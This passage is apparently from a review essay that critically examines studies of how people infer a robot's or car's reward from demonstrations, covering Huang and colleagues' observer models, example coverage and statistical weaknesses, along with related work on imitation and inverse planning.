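Visual distance led to the best lessons and regret to the worst, but the differences between the three ways of comparing trajectories were not quite significant (F(2,163) = 2.69, p = .07). Thresholds and exponentials did not differ significantly either, though exponentials did very slightly worse on average, mostly when combined with visual distance. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may keep a candidate reward in mind because its best trajectory looks like the one they saw, whatever it would earn. They also suggest that remembering which rewards are still possible may be easier than tracking a probability for each.

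Huang later proposed another explanation, that participants may have overlooked the car's acceleration because they watched videos, whereas they would have felt it in a realistic driving simulator. Overlooking it would favor the lesson for visual distance with a threshold, even if people don't actually compare positions, because that lesson held up best in the simulations with a missing feature.

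The researchers then compared this best lesson with the exact-inference lesson and found a significant advantage (p = .025). They take this as support for their main hypothesis that a teacher should allow for imprecise observers. However, they had not predicted which of the five models would work, and they chose which one to compare after seeing the scores. The best of five lessons will often look good partly by luck. A Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of possible comparisons, would raise it from .025 to .125. This correction is rather strict here because all five comparisons would share the same exact-inference group, but the result is still clearly weaker than it looks.

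The two groups also differed in more than the observer model. The exact-inference group saw a single environment, so they saw the car use at most one of the six strategies in the test. The other group saw more examples and could have learned from their variety. Performance didn't correlate with the number of examples, but that doesn't show whether the exact-inference group would have caught up after seeing a few more strategies.

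The 163 residual degrees of freedom in the first result are also puzzling. This number equals the number of scores minus the number of averages the analysis estimates, so with one score per person it cannot exceed the number of people. Yet the researchers kept only 161 people, and some of those were in the exact-inference group, which was not part of this analysis. One possible explanation is that the strategy group was counted twice. The design crosses three ways of comparing trajectories with two kinds of update, giving six cells, but the strategy model gives the same lesson with either update. If the researchers filled both strategy cells with the same people, the analysis treated one group as two independent ones.

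With about 27 people per lesson, a comparison of two lessons has less than an even chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. One kind of update, threshold or exponential, may therefore describe how people learn moderately better than the other, even though the tests found no significant difference between them.

### What a poor Boltzmann lesson can mean

The researchers tested several choices together in each lesson: how trajectories were compared, the kind of update, the value of λ or of the threshold, and the environments the program picked. They tried only one λ for the Boltzmann model on people. The low scores for regret could therefore mean that people don't compare rewards, or that they do but with a different λ from the one tested.

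A study could separate these explanations by giving people several Boltzmann lessons, each planned with a different λ. If people judge by regret, one lesson should work clearly better than the rest, and its λ should help predict their answers. If the lessons work poorly for every plausible λ, the problem is more likely to be regret itself. The same experiment would be useful for visual distance, because its threshold may have suited the participants by chance.

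Testing several lessons for each model would also help. Everyone in a group saw the same sequence of environments, so the scores don't show whether a model was good or the choice of environments was lucky. All the lessons taught the same reward, and a different model might have done best at teaching the reward of a more cautious car.

### Random examples and the need for coverage

To test whether choosing examples helps, Huang and colleagues recruited another 33 people and kept 28. This group saw eight randomly drawn environments, as many as in the longest of the other lessons. Participants who had seen the best planned lesson scored higher than this group, but the difference was not significant (p = .23). Those who had seen the exact-inference lesson seemed to do worse than those who saw random examples.

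To try to find a typical random lesson, the researchers drew 1,000 sequences, ranked them by how much an exact-inference observer would believe in the true reward afterwards, and used the middle one. This ranking may not have been very informative, because an exact-inference observer learned the true reward from the chosen sequence and could have learned it from many others. Two thirds of the environments involve no interaction with the other car, so eight random ones include fewer than three informative ones on average, though a particular sequence can easily have more or fewer.

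The researchers noticed that people did well on strategies they had seen. People who had seen only the opposite of a strategy did worse on it than people who had seen neither. Someone who has seen the car merge only in front of other cars apparently concludes that it always merges in front.

They turned this observation into a count of helpful examples for each test question. The count is the number of examples that show the correct strategy or, if there are none, minus the number that show the opposite strategy. After three examples of merging in front and none of merging behind, the count is 3 for the question about merging in front and −3 for the one about merging behind. Adding one example of merging behind changes the −3 to 1.

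This count correlated strongly with the confidence score (r = 0.83), but each data point was one group's average score on one question. The reported p-value is consistent with 42 points, from seven groups and six questions. Averaging removes most of the variation between people, so the count would predict an individual's answers much less well. The researchers also devised the count after looking at the same answers, so it needed to be tested on new people.

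### What coverage says about reward inference

Huang and colleagues take the need for coverage as a sign that people do something besides infer a reward. People might learn the car's behavior directly, or predict its strategy first and then the details of its trajectory.

However, a Boltzmann observer can make the same mistake. In the delivery robot's worked example, an observer with λ = 1 initially considers the true mud penalty of 3, a penalty of 0 and a penalty of 5.5 equally likely. It expects the robot to drive through the mud in E3 with probability 0.67, because that is the best choice under two of the three penalties. After the robot shows its detour in E2, the penalty of 0 loses most of its probability, and the predicted probability of driving through the mud in E3 falls to 0.53. The lesson raises the observer's belief in the true reward from 0.33 to 0.47 but makes its prediction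 for E3 worse. Showing E3 as well would raise the predicted probability to 0.84.

Worse predictions after a one-sided lesson are therefore compatible with reward inference. But a Boltzmann observer with enough evidence to be nearly certain of the true reward can predict a strategy that the robot has never shown, while someone who copies earlier behavior cannot. The driving study didn't test this difference directly, because nobody measured which rewards the participants still considered possible. Researchers could test it with a lesson that shows only one strategy but distinguishes the true reward from all plausible alternatives, if suitable environments exist.

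### Adding coverage to the lesson

For a second follow-up, the researchers changed the selection program. The new version picks examples as before until none would raise the observer's belief in θ* by more than a small amount. It then adds examples of the strategies that are still missing, using the same observer model to choose an environment for each, so that the extra examples are informative as well as varied. The researchers applied the change only to their best model, so nobody knows how much the Boltzmann lesson would have improved with the added coverage.

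The researchers compared this lesson with one that had a random environment for each of the eight strategies, including the two for environments where the other car doesn't matter. They recruited 63 people for these two lessons and kept 53. The table gives the reported comparisons with the original group that saw random examples.

| Lesson | p-value against random examples |
|---|---|
| Visual distance with a threshold | .23 |
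| Random examples with coverage | .159 |
| Visual distance with a threshold and coverage | .049 |

The lesson that combined the observer model with coverage had the highest average of the four and was the only one significantly better than random examples. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct this result for multiple comparisons. Multiplying the p-value by three, for the three comparisons in the table, would raise it to about .15.

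They also conclude from the table that the observer model is useful, because coverage alone did not significantly beat random examples. But the difference between a significant and a nonsignificant result may not be significant. To show that the model adds something to coverage, they would have to directly compare the two lessons that used coverage, and they report no such test.

The researchers report the overall effect of coverage as F(1,107) = 1.82 and p = .07, but these figures are inconsistent, because that F value corresponds to p = .18. If 1.82 is instead a t statistic, the p-value is right and F should be about 3.3. The paper doesn't give enough information to tell which figure is wrong. Either way, the effect is not significant at the usual .05 level, so the evidence for coverage is mainly the pattern that led the researchers to try it.

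Coverage is still a reasonable precaution for a designer because it adds at most a few examples. A passenger who has seen the car merge both in front and behind is less likely to assume that it always does one or the other. But someone has to define the strategies. Huang used hand-picked rules and suggests that a program could instead group similar environments and trajectories automatically.

### How well the models predict people's ratings

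The scores measure how well each lesson worked. Huang also compared each observer model's predictions with the confidence ratings. An observer's prediction for a trajectory is the average of the trajectory's probabilities under each candidate reward, weighted by the observer's belief in that reward. Suppose a passenger believes a car is aggressive with probability 0.7 and defensive with probability 0.3. If an aggressive car would take a certain trajectory with probability 0.6 and a defensive one with probability 0.1, the passenger should expect it with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45.

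The predictions of the five imprecise observers have correlations of 0.34 to 0.40 with the average ratings, so they account for only 12 to 16 percent of the variation in those ratings. Visual distance produced better lessons than regret, but the correlations are so close together that they give little reason to think visual distance describes people's expectations much better.

Huang then tried a model without a reward. In this model, a passenger in a new situation recalls what the car did in similar ones, as people seem to do when they sort objects into categories. Only examples from the same class of environment count, such as earlier merges, and each example supports only trajectories that follow the same strategy. Among these, trajectories closer to the remembered one are supposed to get more support. But the formula in the thesis uses distance itself as the measure of similarity, which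 would favor trajectories farther away, so either the formula has an error or the program used something else. The recall model's correlation with the ratings was 0.40, about the same as for reward inference.

A hybrid of the two did better, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.61 depending on which observer model was used to infer the reward. The hybrid takes the smaller of the two predictions, so it predicts that a person will expect a trajectory only if that trajectory suits the inferred reward and resembles something they have seen. At best, it accounts for about 37 percent of the variation in the ratings.

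The hybrid also reproduces the coverage finding. If a passenger has seen the car merge only in front, the recall part gives every merge behind a value of zero, and so does the hybrid, even if merging behind would suit the inferred reward well. If the passenger has seen no merges, every merging trajectory gets zero, so the hybrid has no preference between them. This fits the observation that people did better after seeing neither strategy than after seeing only the wrong one. However, it also means the hybrid can't use the inferred reward in situations unlike any the passenger has seen, where reward inference should be most useful.

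Huang designed the hybrid after discovering the need for coverage and tested it on ratings from the same studies, so the correlations may overstate how well it would predict ratings from new people. Huang also didn't test a lesson planned for the hybrid. In the 2019 journal version of the driving study, Huang and colleagues conclude that their original models do not fully capture how people extrapolate from a robot's behavior.

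### When people imitate instead

Whether people infer rewards may depend on the task. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) compared reward inference with imitation, in which a person predicts that the agent will do whatever it did in the most similar example. For imitators, they chose examples that would most reduce errors in other situations. For reward inference, they chose examples with Brown and Niekum's method, which is designed for exact learners, but simulated the learner with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. They note that this learner performs the same computations as the Boltzmann model in the driving study.

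In simulations, learners usually did much better with examples suited to them. On the questions later given to people, simulated learners chose the right action 67 to 100 percent of the time with examples meant for them, and 11 to 33 percent of the time with examples meant for the other kind of learner.

They then tested 147 people on two tasks. One was a grid world in which the color of each square determined its reward. The other was a simulated HIV treatment, with disguised names, in which the agent used six blood measurements to decide which of two drugs to give, if any. Each person studied one set of examples, predicted nine of the agent's actions, and explained how they made the predictions.

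| | HIV treatment | Grid world |
|---|---|---|
| People who described imitation | 78 percent | 15 percent |
| People who described reward inference | One person | 27 percent |
| Correct after examples for imitation | 45 percent | 38 percent |
| Correct after examples for reward inference | 33 percent | 37 percent |
| Correct by guessing | 25 percent | 20 percent |

In the HIV task, most people compared the charts of blood measurements with the ones they had studied, and examples meant for imitation helped them significantly more (p < 0.001). In the grid world, the choice of examples made no significant difference, and more than half of the participants gave explanations too vague to classify.

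Lage and colleagues suggest that people may imitate more in unfamiliar tasks. The Boltzmann model gives a reason to expect this, since an observer can judge regret only by knowing what each action would lead to. Most people can picture where a robot would end up if it turned left, but they don't know how an unnamed drug would change six blood measurements. When people can't foresee the consequences of a robot's actions, the robot may therefore teach better by showing typical situations than large margins.

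In the grid world, the 20 people who described reward inference predicted 66 percent of the actions correctly, compared with 27 percent for the 11 who described imitation (p < 0.001). But the first group did no better with the examples chosen for people who reason that way. They may have predicted more accurately because of how they reasoned about any set of examples, or because they were more careful and able. Some participants also used features that the agent ignored. For example, they thought it was heading for the center of the screen, although they had been told in the instructions that only the colors mattered.

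### Reasoning about costs and trade-offs

Narayan's participants reasoned about rewards more often. In the study, 25 people who explained their answers and a control group of 14 took lessons about a delivery robot and a skateboarding robot. Two coders sorted the 363 explanations by type. They agreed on 78 percent of those they both read, which is moderate agreement after correcting for chance (κ = 0.63). Narayan then classified each person by the type of explanation they gave most often.

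Fifteen people reasoned mostly about costs and trade-offs, two mostly imitated earlier examples, four restated the task, three described how confident or confused they felt, and one fit none of these groups. The first 15 generally still did better than the others in a second test about a day later, although the person who fit no group did better than them on some measures.

Narayan reports no significance test for these differences, and comparisons with groups of one to four people can't establish much. The lessons may also have encouraged this kind of reasoning, because they came from Lee and colleagues' particle filter, which builds lessons around trade-offs between features. Both robots moved through simple grids, so participants could easily work out the alternatives and were in a much better position to infer rewards than the people who studied the HIV treatment.

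The same study offers only weak evidence that explaining and correcting a robot's behavior improves memory. The groups that did so improved between the two tests while the control group got worse, but the differences were not significant for optimal answers (p = .59) or regret (p = .23). Only 8 to 12 people per group returned for the later test.

### Newer tests of similar observers

Research on how people interpret actions continues to support models like the Boltzmann observer, though for other kinds of inference. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge the goals and likely actions of someone building with blocks or crossing an obstacle course. In their model, a plan's probability falls exponentially with the energy its movements require. The model matched people's judgments better than rules of thumb based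 on the distances between the blocks' starting and final positions.

This result is some evidence that people consider costs as well as appearances. In the driving study, by contrast, regret did worse than visual distance. But those rules of thumb compare arrangements of blocks, not whole trajectories, so they are only loosely similar to Huang's visual distance. Shah and colleagues also found that their results hardly depend on the temperature parameter, so even if a model predicts people's judgments well, we may not learn from it which λ a teaching robot should use.

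Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, studied what people infer from everyday stories, such as whether two people who bite from the same burrito are close. In six preregistered experiments with 1,554 participants, their model captured people's inferences about desires, circumstances and relationships. They tested the model by fitting its parameters to people's changes of belief in all but one scenario, then predicting the changes in the remaining one. A driving study could similarly fit λ to people's beliefs after some examples and check the model's predictions for others. That would test the observer model directly instead of judging it by how well a single lesson works.

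People may not expect a robot to act optimally. In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) showed participants an agent moving through a grid and asked them to infer its goal. Their guesses fit a model in which people expect humanlike moves better than one in which people expect optimal moves. The Boltzmann observer allows for mistakes, but it always assigns an optimal trajectory at least as much probability as any other. If passengers expect a car to drive as people do, an optimal but unusual maneuver could lower their belief in the true reward.

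People's errors can also be systematic. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) had 30 people teach a sorting rule to a virtual learner. When the learner's program allowed for biases such as seeking confirmation of what one expects, its feedback led people to choose more informative examples. In the driving study, people were the learners instead, but a passenger with the same bias might discount a maneuver that contradicts an early impression of the car. A single λ cannot represent this bias because it weights evidence for and against an impression equally.

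None of these studies used a Boltzmann observer to choose examples that teach a robot's reward. A paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) comes closer. Its method selects demonstrations to suit the user's current beliefs about the reward. The paper reports better results for the learner's policy but leaves studies with people to future work. The driving study seems to be the only one that gave people lessons planned for a Boltzmann observer.
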